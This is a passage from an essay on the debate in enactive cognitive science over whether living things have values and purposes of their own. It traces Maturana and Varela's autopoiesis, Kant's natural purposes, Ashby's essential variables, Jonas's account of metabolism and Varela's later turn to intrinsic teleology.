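# Do living things have values of their own? The debate over norms in enactive cognitive science

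## The question and the terms it needs

A bacterium in water with more sugar on one side than the other will move towards the sugar. It swims straight for a second or so, then tumbles to a random new heading. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so over many runs it drifts up the gradient. A thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 and off when the room gets warmer. Anyone watching can say what each system is aiming at. Most people would add that sugar is good for the bacterium, which lives on it, but few would say that 20 degrees is good for the thermostat, which comes to no harm in a room at 12. The debate over norms in enactive cognitive science is about whether this difference is real, or whether both goals exist only in an observer's description.

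Enactive cognitive science treats cognition as something a living being does as it keeps itself alive and deals with its surroundings, rather than as the processing of information about a world fixed in advance. Its adherents look for the roots of mind in the simplest organisms. Many hold that even a single cell relates to its surroundings as good or bad for its continued existence, which they call sense-making.

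The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) took both sides of the question at different times. In the 1970s he and Humberto Maturana, who together coined the word "autopoiesis" for the way living systems produce their own components, held that purposes belong to the observer's description. By the end of his life he had changed his mind, and in *Life after Kant* Weber and Varela (2002) called organisms "subjects having purposes according to values encountered in the making of their living".

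### Three claims about goals

Discussions of the bacterium tend to run three claims together:

1. An observer can describe the system as having goals.
2. Some states are good or bad for the system itself.
3. Others have a moral reason to care about those states.

The first claim is easy to make. A pendulum pushed to either side swings back, so an observer can say that it seeks the centre. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) explains that such a statement might report an objective fact, reflect a human habit of mind that science should drop, or express a useful way of thinking that is not literally true.

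Suppose that saying a system has a goal reports a fact about it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose account Okasha reviews, thought that goal-directed systems have two marks that anyone can check. They reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes (plasticity), and they keep to it by adjusting themselves when something disturbs them (persistence). The human body shows both marks when it holds the water content of the blood near 90 per cent. A thermostat wired to a good heater shows them too, since it brings the room to 20 degrees from 12 or from 17, even with a window open. Nagel meant his account to cover inanimate systems. So even if it is a fact that the thermostat has a goal, that doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good for the thermostat.

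In living things, too, the goal can differ from the benefit. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to light, and an observer who experiments with lamps will conclude that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. Okasha suggests that the benefit probably lies in something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators.

The second claim, unlike the first, implies that something is at stake for the system, and the third goes further. Penicillin is bad for the streptococci in a child's throat, if anything is bad for a bacterium, yet hardly anyone thinks the doctor who prescribes it has a reason to hesitate on their account. One can therefore accept the second claim and reject the third. It is much harder to accept the third and reject the second, at least where the third concerns moral status, the standing of a being whose good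 others must take into account for its own sake. If nothing is good or bad for a thing, it has no good of its own for others to take into account. People have reasons to protect a painting, for example, but not because anything is good or bad for the painting itself.

### Good for whom

Those who defend the second claim often call the bacterium's values "intrinsic", a word that is easily misunderstood. The value of 20 degrees is observer-relative because it exists only in someone's description or evaluation, here that of the person who set the dial and wants a warm room. The value that enactivists find in sugar is organism-relative, meaning that it exists only in relation to a cell with the right metabolism. Weber and Varela reuse an earlier example of Varela's, in which sucrose is food only when a bacterium swims towards it and its metabolism uses the molecule to keep the cell going. Sucrose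 can form a gradient and cross a membrane whether or not anything eats it, but it has no value as food for a species that lacks the enzymes to break it down.

Organism-relative value, if it exists, varies with the kind of organism but does not depend on anyone's opinion or description of it. Similarly, chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to most people, whatever a dog's owner believes. Weber and Varela make a similar point when they write that purposiveness is objective, but "not in an absolute sense", since it holds only if there is an organism for which things matter.

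A thing would have absolute value if its existence made the universe better, independent of any point of view. Moral philosophers often use "intrinsic value" in roughly this sense, which is how the confusion arises. The enactive claim does not require absolute value. Someone can hold that sugar is good for a bacterium and also think the world would be no worse if the species had never evolved.

### Kant's natural purpose

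The modern form of the problem goes back to 1790, when Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement*, tried to say what sets a living thing apart from a machine. He modelled purpose on things that exist because someone first had a concept of them. An owner builds a house, for instance, because of the thought of the rent it will bring in. Organisms resemble artefacts in that their parts make sense only by reference to the whole, as the wheels of a watch do, but nobody assembles an organism.

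Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, which he defined provisionally as something that is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree meets this definition in three ways. It produces other trees of its kind. It grows by turning what it takes in from outside into its own kind of material. Its parts also sustain one another, since the tree produces its leaves but will die if it repeatedly loses them. A watch does none of this. One wheel moves another without producing it, and a watch that has lost a part does not grow a new one.

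Kant stopped short of concluding that trees really have purposes. The only cause he knew of in which the whole comes before the parts was an idea in a mind, and he saw no justification for placing a mind inside the tree or behind it. He also thought that the laws of matter, which for him meant Newton's, could not make the tree's form intelligible to human beings. He therefore held that the concept of a natural purpose is regulative and not constitutive, meaning that it guides the study of organisms without stating what they are. In section 75 he distinguishes two claims. The first is that only a cause acting on intentions could have produced certain things in nature. The second is that human cognitive powers leave people no other way of judging how those things are possible. Kant asserted only the second, which is about human judgment rather than the things themselves.

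On Weber and Varela's reading, Kant thought the human mind could not do without this "as if", so he did not mean it as a stopgap until someone found the proper causal explanation. Kant himself compared the anatomist's assumption that nothing in a creature is in vain with the physicist's assumption that nothing happens by chance, and thought neither could give up their assumption. The purpose therefore depends on a judging mind, but not on any particular judge's preferences. Kant's position also leaves open what, if anything, lies behind the appearance of purpose.

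Kant's view has a well-known difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* points out, it is unclear what it means to regard something "as if" it were designed while not believing that it was. The Kant scholar Hannah Ginsborg's solution is that people can hold an organism to a norm without supposing that anyone made it to meet that norm. An example from Philippe Huneman, cited in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a paper on Kant's legacy in the philosophy of biology, illustrates this. The same physical laws account for a healthy chick and for one too malformed to live, and nothing in physics makes the healthy one special, yet a biologist says that the other's development went wrong. Andrea Gambarotto is less hopeful about rescuing Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers the view unstable because Kant never managed to free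 the notion of purpose from that of intention.

If Gambarotto is right, anyone who could explain purposes without intentions would remove Kant's main reason for the "as if". Enactivists try to give such an explanation. However, *With Kant, Beyond Kant* classes enactivism among the approaches that use purposiveness to explain other things and never explain purposiveness itself. To the extent that this criticism is fair, it matters a good deal, because someone who doubts that bacteria have purposes will not accept purposes as a starting point.

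Kant also made a distinction that corresponds to the one between organism-relative and absolute value. He thought that the internal form of a blade of grass is enough for people to judge it a natural purpose. To say that the grass exists for a purpose is a further claim, which its usefulness to other things can't establish. The ox needs grass and people need the ox, but that leaves the question of why people should exist, which we can't answer by studying nature.

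### Teleonomy

Darwin's theory let biologists explain useful organs without a designer. They kept using the language of purpose but were unsure what to make of it. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" to deal with this. According to Okasha, the word was originally meant to distinguish a respectable, objective kind of goal-directedness, which natural selection had produced in organisms, from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan.

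The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who adopted the word, used the bacterium as one of his examples. He said that the goal of its movement is to reach water with more oxygen, and that this is a goal because an evolved genetic program contains the instructions for the movement. Since the program exists before the movement starts, no effect has to come before its cause. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but does not seem to have a goal.

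Weber and Varela use "teleonomy" differently, to mean purpose in the "as-if" mode. A biologist says that the heart beats in order to pump blood, but assumes that a plain factual description could always replace the sentence. This is the sense that matters in the dispute over norms, because the later Varela opposed it. The older sense is still in use, however, so a critic who calls the bacterium's purposes "merely teleonomic" could mean either that they are real products of natural selection or that they are not real at all.

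### Essential variables and the viability region

A more exact vocabulary came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby disliked defining adaptive behaviour as the animal "responding correctly", since "correctly" could only mean what the experimenter thought the animal ought to do. He proposed a test that didn't depend on the experimenter's opinion. Every species has some variables that are closely tied to survival, such as body temperature or blood pressure. He called these essential variables. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within the limits that the animal's physiology can tolerate.

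Ashby's figures for blood sugar illustrate this. The concentration of glucose should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, because the tissues starve below that range and other harm follows above it. A drop of 0.03 from 0.10 leaves the concentration at 0.07, just inside the range. At about that point the adrenal glands start to release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. The same drop from 0.08 leaves the animal at 0.05, outside the range. With a second essential variable the range becomes an area, and with many it becomes a region in a many-dimensional space. Later writers call the set of states in which a system can continue to exist its viability region. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006), one of the main theorists of the enactive school, described the edge similarly in his lecture slides, saying that an organism whose essential variables leave their viable limits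 faces disintegration or the loss of its identity.

The thermostat has limits too. Suppose it works at any temperature between minus 10 and 60 degrees. The owner could turn the dial from 20 to 5 or 30 without shortening the device's life, so the temperature it maintains is unrelated to what it needs in order to last. The bacterium, by contrast, swims towards what it needs.

That difference is real, and an engineer could measure it, but two doubts remain about how much it proves. Ashby identified essential variables by changing a variable a good deal and seeing whether the animal recovered or kept changing until it became something very different, and "very different" leaves room for judgement. Deciding where the viability region ends also takes judgement. Some bacteria survive hunger by turning into spores, which do almost nothing for years and then revive. A researcher interested in survival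 will put the spore inside the viability region, while one who thinks of life as active metabolism may well put it outside.

The other doubt concerns the step from "the system cannot exist in this state" to "this state is bad for the system". An ice cube lasts only below zero degrees, yet nobody thinks a warm kitchen is bad for the ice, though it may be bad for the person who wanted a cold drink. Enactivists answer that the ice does nothing to stay frozen, whereas a bacterium rebuilds its own membrane and enzymes from what it takes in and would fall apart if it stopped. Critics can accept all this and still say that it describes a more elaborate mechanism, and that the observer has added the word "bad".

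## 1970 to 1980: Maturana and Varela place purpose in the observer's description

Both essays in Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) attribute words such as "purpose" to the observer. The first is Maturana's *Biology of Cognition* (1970), and the second is "Autopoiesis", which he and Varela wrote in 1972.

Maturana taught biology to medical students in Santiago, who kept asking him what all living things have had in common since life began. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete unless he already knew what a living thing was. He decided that purpose would not help either, because saying what a thing is for requires mentioning something else, and he wanted an account of the living system on its own. In their joint essay, he and Varela therefore asked which processes must occur in a system for it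 to be alive, and they appealed to no force or principle outside physics.

### The definition of autopoiesis

They called a living thing an autopoietic machine. By "machine" they meant mainly that relations among the parts, rather than some vital force, explain what the whole does. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components, and the components must meet two conditions:

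1. Through their interactions they continually regenerate the network of processes that produced them.
2. They make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist, by determining where it begins and ends.

A cell's DNA helps determine which proteins the cell makes. Some of these proteins are enzymes, which help make more proteins, fats and DNA, while small molecules speed up or slow down the reactions. The products therefore keep the network going, as the first condition requires. Some of them also form the membrane that separates the cell from the water around it, which meets the second condition.

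The second condition excludes some systems that seem close to meeting the first. In an autocatalytic reaction, for example, the product speeds up its own production. But if the reaction takes place in a flask, it fails the second condition, because the chemicals are kept together by the flask, which the reaction did not make.

A car fails the first condition because none of the processes in it makes its pistons or doors, which came from a factory. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A crystal fails because the relative positions of its components, not any process of production, make it a crystal of a certain kind. In a cell, the positions of the components change all the time while the network of production continues.

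Maturana and Varela claimed that every living thing is autopoietic and that every autopoietic physical system is alive. They left reproduction out of the definition because an individual has to exist before it can reproduce. They also distinguished a system's organization, the relations that make it a system of its kind, from its structure, its actual parts and relations at a given moment. A cell's structure can change a great deal while its organization stays the same. Ashby had described animals as keeping variables such as blood sugar within limits, whereas Maturana and Varela held that a living system keeps its own organization constant.

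### The argument against purpose

The chapter "Dispensability of Teleonomy" is less than three pages long. Maturana and Varela used "teleonomy" for the apparent purpose, or built-in project, that many biologists treated as a defining feature of life. Their main example of such a biologist was Jacques Monod, of France. Nobody in this dispute believed in vital forces, so Maturana and Varela were arguing against the kind of purpose that biologists accepted as scientific, including the genetic program that Mayr found in his bacterium.

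Maturana and Varela hold that to explain something is to show how its components generate it by interacting, so an explanation may cite only processes that operate in the system. An observer sees both the system and its surroundings, and can relate the two. Maturana and Varela call what an observer says from this position the domain of description. They argue that purpose belongs to this domain because a machine has a purpose only in some wider context, such as the use a person makes of it, and the observer supplies that context. Function belongs there too, since someone who says that the heart's function is to pump blood has taken the state of the whole body as a goal and described the heart by its contribution to that goal. The heartbeat does move the blood, but the person describing it adds the idea that it happens *for* that result. Maturana and Varela conclude that purposes and functions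 do not explain how a living system works, and that living systems are "purposeless systems".

According to this argument, the chemistry inside the bacterium explains when it tumbles in the sugar gradient, and adding "in order to feed" identifies no further process. An observer who predicts that the cell will end up near the sugar has thought through its successive states, but the last state does not cause the earlier ones.

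Maturana and Varela do accept that talk of purpose can be useful. If you tell someone that a device is for keeping a room warm, they can work out much of its design, which is quicker than hearing a list of parts. But an observer can describe any system that follows a predictable course in this way, including the pendulum that "seeks" the centre.

Maturana had already compared a living system to a pilot who flies and lands in total darkness by instruments alone. When his friends congratulate him on the landing, the pilot is puzzled, because all he did was keep the readings within certain limits. For Maturana, "landing" belongs to the friends' description of the flight. The comparison is imperfect, because even if the pilot knows nothing of the runway, he has the goal of keeping the readings within those limits.

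### Codes, development and regulation

Biologists say that DNA codes for proteins. Maturana and Varela reply that certain molecules react in ways that yield specific products, and that "code" compares this with something people do when they design things. Maturana illustrates the point by imagining two groups of thirteen workers, each building a house. The first group has a leader and a set of plans showing walls, pipes and windows. In the second group, each worker has a copy of the same book, which contains instructions for what to do in each position relative to the other workers but no mention of a house. Both groups end up with a house, but only the first had a representation of one. Maturana thinks the genome resembles the second group's book. Stafford Beer, the British cybernetician who wrote the preface to the joint essay, recalls that its remarks on coding at first seemed "plainly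 wrong", though he later accepted them.

Maturana and Varela treat development in the same way. An embryo seems to be on its way to becoming an adult only to an observer who has both stages in view. The organism itself is a complete autopoietic unit at every moment. This implies that an embryo cannot fall short of any norm. When a biologist says that a malformed chick's development went wrong, the standard comes from the biologist's comparison with other chicks.

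Regulation is perhaps the hardest case, because it so clearly seems to happen inside the cell. Suppose substance A acts on B, which acts on C, and as a result the cell makes less of D. An observer of the whole sequence may say that A controls the production of D. In the cell, however, each substance acts only on the next. In *Cognition* (1978), Maturana extends the point to homeostasis, which means keeping a variable within limits. The whole takes no part in the processes its components carry out, so only someone describing the whole can say that it regulates itself.

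This is awkward for the theory because Maturana and Varela themselves describe autopoietic machines as homeostatic. In 1970 Maturana even wrote that the function of a living system's circular organization is to produce and maintain that organization. They could reply that these are convenient ways of saying that some relations stay the same while the components change, but they still found this vocabulary hard to avoid.

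Varela soon relaxed the rule about codes. In passages from his *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), quoted in Whitaker's dictionary of the theory's terms, *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (2003), he still preferred explanations that cite the actual processes. But he thought biologists may treat a triplet of DNA bases as a symbol for an amino acid, provided the symbol abbreviates a regular chain of reactions inside the cell. Then, he wrote, "the cell itself contains the 'interpretation' for the symbol". So by 1979 he thought that the system's own organization could make some of an observer's descriptions more legitimate than others.

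### What Maturana said about values

The chapter on teleonomy is about purpose and function and does not discuss what is good or bad for an organism, so it does not support the claim that value resides in the observer. Values come up in the postscript of the 1970 essay. The book's own index lists only names, but Whitaker's separate *Topical Index* (1993) gives page 57 for the choice of a frame of reference for values.

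On that page and the next, Maturana writes about human beings. He says ethics and morality arise as comments that people make on their own behaviour when they observe themselves. He argues that any final frame of reference is relative, so there can be no absolute system of values, and people ought to choose their frame explicitly. In his view, they have avoided doing so by appealing to God or by pretending that reason could decide the matter. It can't, he argues, because every rational system starts from premises that people accept without proof. He proposes "aesthetic seduction" instead, which means attracting people to a frame of reference that suits their desires.

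That comes close to the summary, at least for human values. But in the same postscript, Maturana writes that a person's only final reference for valid behaviour is successful interactions that directly or indirectly serve to maintain his living organization. Nobody chose this standard, and it varies with the organism, so it looks like organism-relative value.

It is less clear what Maturana would have said about the bacterium. In the nearest passage, he says that meaning is an observer's description of how a way of behaving is relevant to maintaining the organism's circular organization, and that it has no place in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Presumably he would have said the same about "good for the bacterium". But he does not say that the relevance itself exists only in the description, and his definition of a cognitive system depends on it. Such a system can act "with relevance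 to the maintenance of itself", and he counts every organism as one, with or without a nervous system.

The later texts don't settle the question. In his introduction to the 1980 volume, Maturana says that every kind of society is biologically legitimate, though people may not find them all equally desirable. To dislike a society, a person has to be able to step back and observe it. If people couldn't do this, he thinks, it would not seem to matter how far society fixed their conduct, because they couldn't want anything else. Value here seems to depend on an observer. He and Varela use "observer" to mean a living system that can use language to respond to its own descriptions, so a bacterium cannot be one.

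In the joint essay, however, Maturana and Varela attack those who used evolutionary theory to justify sacrificing individuals to the species or the state. They say that individuals are not biologically dispensable and that an individual's significance rests on its autopoietic organization. They do not mention an observer there. They also planned an appendix on social and ethical implications, but Maturana reports that they left it out because they never agreed on its content. The claim that value resides in the observer therefore fits Maturana's own writing on human values quite well, but attributing it to both men as a view about bacteria requires an inference from what they said about purpose and meaning.

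### Does the argument work?

The argument is strong against its intended target. Someone who explains a movement by its goal must still explain the mechanism, and once they have, it is hard to see what the goal adds to the explanation. If the definition of autopoiesis succeeds, it also picks out living things without mentioning purpose. But "purposeless", the word in the chapter's conclusion, is a stronger claim than "dispensable", the word in its title, because a living thing could have a purpose that explanations of it don't need to mention.

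A key may fit one lock and not another. A complete account of the key's metal and shape need not mention either lock, and "fits" relates the key to something outside it. People choose which lock to ask about, but whether the key fits doesn't depend on anyone's description. In the same way, an observer may be free to choose whether to consider the bacterium together with the sugar, without having any say in whether the sugar keeps it alive. Maturana and Varela show that purpose is relational and isn't one of the causes at work in the system, but they need a further premise to conclude that it exists only in the observer's description.

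They could answer that purpose involves more than fit. It implies that one outcome is the right one, and a key that doesn't fit has failed only if somebody wanted the door open. This seems to me their best reply, and it is similar to the point about the ice cube in the warm kitchen. The question then is whether anything about the bacterium itself could make one outcome the right one. The chapter's only claim on that question is that a machine's states follow necessarily from its organization and the conditions it meets. That claim is about what will happen, and it leaves open whether the result is good or bad for the machine.

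Maturana wrote in 1970 that "anything said is said by an observer", and that includes anything said about autopoiesis. If a feature were observer-relative merely because someone describes it, autopoiesis would be observer-relative too, and the argument would not set purpose apart. In the 1980 introduction, Maturana grants that characterizing a system also describes it, but he distinguishes stating the conditions under which the system exists from describing it in a context. Autopoiesis is one of the conditions for a cell's existence, and purpose is not.

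### An identity that does not depend on an observer

This reply relies on the idea that a cell is a definite thing whatever anyone says about it, and Maturana and Varela state that idea explicitly. They say that autopoietic machines subordinate all their changes to maintaining their own organization, and so keep "an identity which is independent of their interactions with an observer". The machines' own operations also determine their boundaries. Allopoietic machines have neither feature, and an observer has to decide what belongs to them by deciding what counts as their input and output.

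Beer's preface illustrates this with a car. Seen as a means of transport, a car takes in water for the radiator and produces movement. But if two men push a car with a flat battery over to another car, start it with a pair of leads, and run the engine hard in neutral, movement is the input and hot water is one of the outputs. The car is the same, but what counts as the system has changed with the observer's interest. A cell's membrane, by contrast, stays where it is whatever the observer is interested in.

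The claim departed from Maturana's 1970 essay, which said that a continuously changing living system strictly keeps its identity only with respect to an observer. The joint essay's stronger version is the one that mattered later.

Enactive writers, eventually including Varela, understandably found a basis for intrinsic norms in autopoiesis. Nobody set the cell the task of keeping its organization, as someone sets a thermostat's dial. The cell is an individual without anyone's help, so it is something that events can be good or bad for. Whether an event lets the network continue or ends it is also a matter of fact. If the cell's identity is its own, and consists in maintaining this organization, then the difference between what sustains it and what destroys it appears to be its own as well. The word "subordinates" encourages this reading, since people usually subordinate means to ends. Even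 Beer, who praised the essay for destroying teleology, added that a human being gets to keep his identity, "which alone is his 'purpose'".

Maturana and Varela did not take this step, and what they meant by "subordinates" helps to explain why. Maturana wrote in 1978 that everything in an autopoietic system is subordinate to autopoiesis, and that otherwise the system disintegrates. In this sense, subordination means that any system that is still autopoietic has undergone only changes that left its autopoiesis intact. It doesn't imply any effort by the system. Similarly, a sandcastle that is still standing has been hit only by waves too weak to flatten it, and no one concludes that it is trying to stay up. Maturana and Varela insisted that a cell, unlike a sandcastle, rebuilds itself, but they took this to be a difference in mechanism.

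Maturana and Varela also did not think that death made living things special. They point out that any unit, whether a car or a cell, disintegrates if it loses the organization that defines it. A system is either autopoietic or not, with nothing in between, so a half-starved bacterium is exactly as autopoietic as a well-fed one. Even if death is bad for bacteria, it doesn't follow from the definition alone that hunger is.

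The last reason is what Maturana and Varela meant by "purpose". Their glossary defines a machine's purpose as the use that people can make of it, and purpose in general as the possession of an internal project or program. A cell that no one uses and that contains no representation of a goal has no purpose under either definition. But neither definition covers a stake that a system might have in its own continuation. Varela later meant something else by the word, so he could say that cells have purposes while still denying that they have users or programs.

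## 1991 to 2002: Varela comes to hold that organisms have purposes of their own

The enactive approach took its classic form in 1991, when Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind*. They rejected the idea that evolution makes organisms as well adapted as they can be. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, the philosopher Nathaniel Barrett says this idea underlies the standard picture of the mind as a device for solving problems.

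### Selection that only rules things out

Varela and his co-authors replaced the optimum with a minimum. They held that natural selection removes what cannot survive but does not sort the rest into better and worse. Barrett calls the resulting norms purely proscriptive, because they rule out some states without ranking the rest. Similarly, two students who pass a pass/fail exam get the same result, even if one answered far more questions correctly.

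On the autopoietic view, any organism that has not disintegrated is adapted, and no living thing is better adapted than another. Suppose one strain of bacteria takes ten seconds to find sugar and another takes twenty. If both get enough to live on, they are equally well adapted. If the fast strain eats everything and the slow one starves, the slow one has failed only by dying, not by falling short of some ideal bacterium. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, a lecture in Varela's memory, describes the disagreement as one between optimizing adaptation and merely conserving it.

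The book calls this picture "evolution as natural drift". A reviewer for Leonardo, a journal of art and science, found it liberating, and worried that researchers' uncritical copying of Darwinian selection in computer models could lead to social Darwinism. Maturana and Varela had attacked the same misuse of evolutionary theory in 1972.

On the proscriptive view, an observer can no longer judge an organism against the best possible design, but can still distinguish what can live from what can't. Selection, however, rules things out only in the sense that they don't last. A sieve rules out large stones, and nobody thinks falling through it is good for the small ones. To derive a value from the limit on what can live, Varela had to explain how that limit relates to the organism itself.

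### Why sucrose is food

Varela addressed this in another 1991 text, the essay "Organism: A Meshwork of Selfless Selves". He reworked parts of it for a conference lecture on artificial life in the early 1990s. The lecture didn't appear until 1997, as *Patterns of Life*, so it looks like a more recent statement of his views than it is.

Varela starts by proposing that an organism is a process that continually produces its own identity, and that this identity gives it a point of reference for everything it deals with. By "identity" he means the organism's unity, not anything psychological.

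A biologist can describe the swimming bacterium in purely physical terms, citing the effect of sucrose on its membrane, the thickness of the liquid and the beat of its flagella. But she picks out these facts from countless others because together they make up the way the bacterium feeds. Without the bacterium, nothing in the water would be food. Varela uses "environment" for the surroundings as an observer describes them without reference to the organism, and "world" for the surroundings as they matter to the organism. He calls the difference between the two a "surplus of signification".

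This reverses Maturana's 1970 view, which placed meaning in the observer's description. Varela now thinks that an observer who attends only to the chemistry will find no significance there, because the sugar gets its significance from the organism.

Varela's argument depends on self-production and not just on the fit between a molecule and a mechanism. On his account, sucrose is food when the metabolism uses it "in a way that allows its identity to continue", so the sugar helps maintain the system that uses it. The fact that sucrose is food only for some things is weak evidence by itself. Petrol is fuel only for an engine that burns it, but it does not rebuild the engine, and nobody concludes that it matters to the engine.

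Varela adds that a living system always lacks something. When a metabolite runs low or the membrane tears, the cell acts on what is missing "so that identity might be maintained". He insists that "no teleology is implied" in the words "so that".

A computer simulation that he published with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe in 1974 helps explain what he means. Two kinds of particle, substrates and a few catalysts, move at random on a grid. The catalysts turn substrates into links, which can join into chains and eventually decay. Substrates pass easily through a chain, loose links hardly ever do, and catalysts never do. Sometimes a chain closes into a loop around a catalyst. The catalyst keeps making links inside, and most of them stay there, so when part of the loop decays, spare links are nearby to close the gap. The rules of the simulation cover only how particles move, react, join and decay,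 though someone watching might say that the loop makes links *so that* it will stay whole. Varela thinks the same holds for the cell. To him, saying that a cell makes its parts "so that" it will stay whole means only that it is organized in such a way that a breakdown sets off a repair.

In the early 1990s, Varela already thought that things have significance for a bacterium whether or not anyone describes them, and he traced the "semantic values" of all organisms to their self-produced identity. But he still denied that the bacterium has purposes.

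### The emails of 1999

Varela never explained in print why he gave up that denial. *Life after Kant*, his 2002 paper with the German scholar Andreas Weber, declares teleology intrinsic to organisms but does not mention that Varela had once held the opposite. The best evidence is an exchange of emails that Thompson found later and quotes in a note to his lecture.

In June 1999 Thompson wrote to Varela that Varela's old position on teleology seemed inconsistent with his commitment to phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies experience as people live it. Both men had been reading Kant and the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas argued that nobody can recognize a thing as alive without recognizing it as purposive, and that only an embodied agent that knows purpose first-hand can do so. Thompson asked whether Varela still rejected teleology in light of this argument. Varela replied that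 he was "still quite suspicious". He preferred to talk of sense-making, which he thought more constructive than the "elusive principle of purpose", and said that whether sense-making turned into teleology was "another matter".

Thompson objected that sense-making was arguably a teleological notion already. The objection is a good one. On Varela's account, sucrose is significant because it helps the bacterium's identity to continue. If continuing is not an aim or a good for the bacterium, then sucrose has effects on it, as everything it touches does, and it is hard to see what the word "significance" adds. If continuing is an aim or a good, then Varela's account already included purpose, though he didn't admit it.

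Thompson raised the matter again in December. This time Varela answered that he had come to a "broader view" on which "you do recover a full fledged teleology", one intrinsic to "life in action". He no longer thought that teleology required a source of purpose outside the living process.

Thompson selected these excerpts, and he had been arguing for the view that Varela came to accept. Still, they show that Varela changed his mind in the second half of 1999 and that he, not just his co-author, held the conclusion of *Life after Kant*.

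Thompson mentions Varela's immersion in phenomenology and his deeper study of biologists influenced by Kant as reasons for the change. More tentatively, he suggests that illness played a part. Varela had a liver transplant and chemotherapy in his last years, which gave him an intense experience of his own body's struggle to survive. This may well explain why the idea came to seem right to him, but it has to be judged by the argument in the paper, much of which comes from Jonas.

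### Jonas on metabolism and death

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher, began developing his account of the organism in the early 1950s, about two decades before Maturana and Varela wrote about autopoiesis. He started from metabolism. A stone lasts because its matter stays where it is, but an organism lasts only by exchanging its matter. Molecules continually pass through a bacterium, while its form persists. In a passage that Weber and Varela quote, Jonas says that an organism that ever became the same as the sum of its matter would have ceased to live. He believed that people can separate a lifeless thing's form from its matter only in thought, whereas an organism's form and matter are really distinct.

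Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free because it does not depend on any particular molecules, but needful because it must keep getting new ones or die. Matter left to itself would not settle into the shape of a bacterium, so death is possible at every moment and certain in the end. Weber and Varela borrow the German word *Sorge*, "concern", for the organism's situation under this threat. Jonas also asked whether "mortality is the narrow door" through which value entered an indifferent universe. The idea, on which he also built an ethics, is that something that could not be lost would have nothing at stake.

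Maturana and Varela had seen nothing special in death, since any unit disintegrates when it loses its organization. Jonas's account points to a difference they overlooked. A parked car keeps its organization without doing anything, at least until it rusts, whereas an active cell that stops working soon loses its organization. Dormant spores are a problem for his account because they exchange very little matter. A candle flame is also a problem because it isn't alive, yet it keeps its form while matter streams through it and goes out when the wax is gone. Weber and Varela think that Jonas lacked a scientific theory of self-production, and autopoiesis provides one. It would exclude the flame, which doesn't build its own boundary the way a cell builds its membrane.

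In return, Jonas gave them a way to talk about the organism from within. He held that "life can only be known by life". Thompson explains the idea with a bodiless mathematician who knows the position of every particle in the universe. According to Jonas, this mathematician could never work out from those positions that some of the particles make up an organism. Living people can see it because they know from their own case what it is to be a body that has to keep itself alive.

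Kant thought that only an intellect quite different from the human one could directly grasp how a living whole is possible. Weber and Varela reply that people have something like that intellect because they are organisms themselves. They write that people are living beings before they are scientists, and have "the evidence of our intrinsic teleology" in them.

They also borrow Jonas's answer to people who accept explanations in terms of causes but not purposes. He argued that people first learn about causes by pushing against things and feeling them resist. If the idea of cause comes from bodily experience, a scientist can't dismiss the idea of purpose merely because it has the same origin.

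### The argument of 2002

Weber and Varela do not number their steps, but their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An organism is a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary, and so produces itself as an individual.
2. It can do this only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings, and it would fall apart if the process stopped. Its existence is therefore precarious.
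3. As long as the organism lives, all its changes serve to keep this process going.
4. In keeping itself going, the organism affirms its own existence. Its continuation is therefore a purpose that it has and a value for it.
5. An individual with this concern has a point of view, from which things matter according to what they mean for its continuation.
6. Everything that affects the organism therefore has a place on a scale of value for it, as something to approach or to escape.

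They conclude that purposes and values belong to the organism and that an observer does not have to supply them.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about chemistry and physics, and a critic can accept both. Maturana and Varela had already accepted premise 3 in 1972, while calling living systems "purposeless". So premise 3 can't show that organisms have purposes, unless its meaning has changed.

The premise may have changed a little. Maturana meant only that a living system has not undergone any change that destroyed it. Weber and Varela write that the organism's changes must always be "directed to maintain" it, which suggests an aim. Read that way, the premise is doubtful as well as question-begging. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver to spawn and then die, and it would be odd to say that the journey maintains them.

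Thompson tries to reconcile the two periods. He points out that autopoiesis can still be defined without mentioning purpose, as Maturana and Varela showed. He suggests that purpose arises only when an actual autopoietic system interacts with its surroundings, so it is a relation between the two and not part of the system's organization. This removes a conflict with the 1972 definition, but not with Maturana and Varela's description of actual living systems as "purposeless". It also fits Weber and Varela's claim in the 2002 paper that organisms have the purpose of making sense of their surroundings, but not their claim that organisms have a more basic purpose of maintaining their own identity, or their description of autopoiesis as "embodied teleology".

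### From self-maintenance to self-affirmation

Premise 4 is the weakest step, and most of what is new in the argument depends on it. Weber and Varela say that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". But to affirm something is to approve of it, and nothing in the account of membranes and enzymes involves approval. Precariousness does not establish self-affirmation either. A process that would stop without constant renewal needs that renewal to continue, but it does not follow that continuing is good for it. Barrett likewise questions whether precariousness justifies saying that an organism values itself positively.

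Weber and Varela fill the gap by appealing to human experience. They say that in daily life we find a "Yes!" to our continued existence, and they call this the "mother-value of all values", from which all other values are supposed to descend. They introduce the phrase while discussing how people experience themselves, and only later speak of the "desire" of even the simplest organisms.

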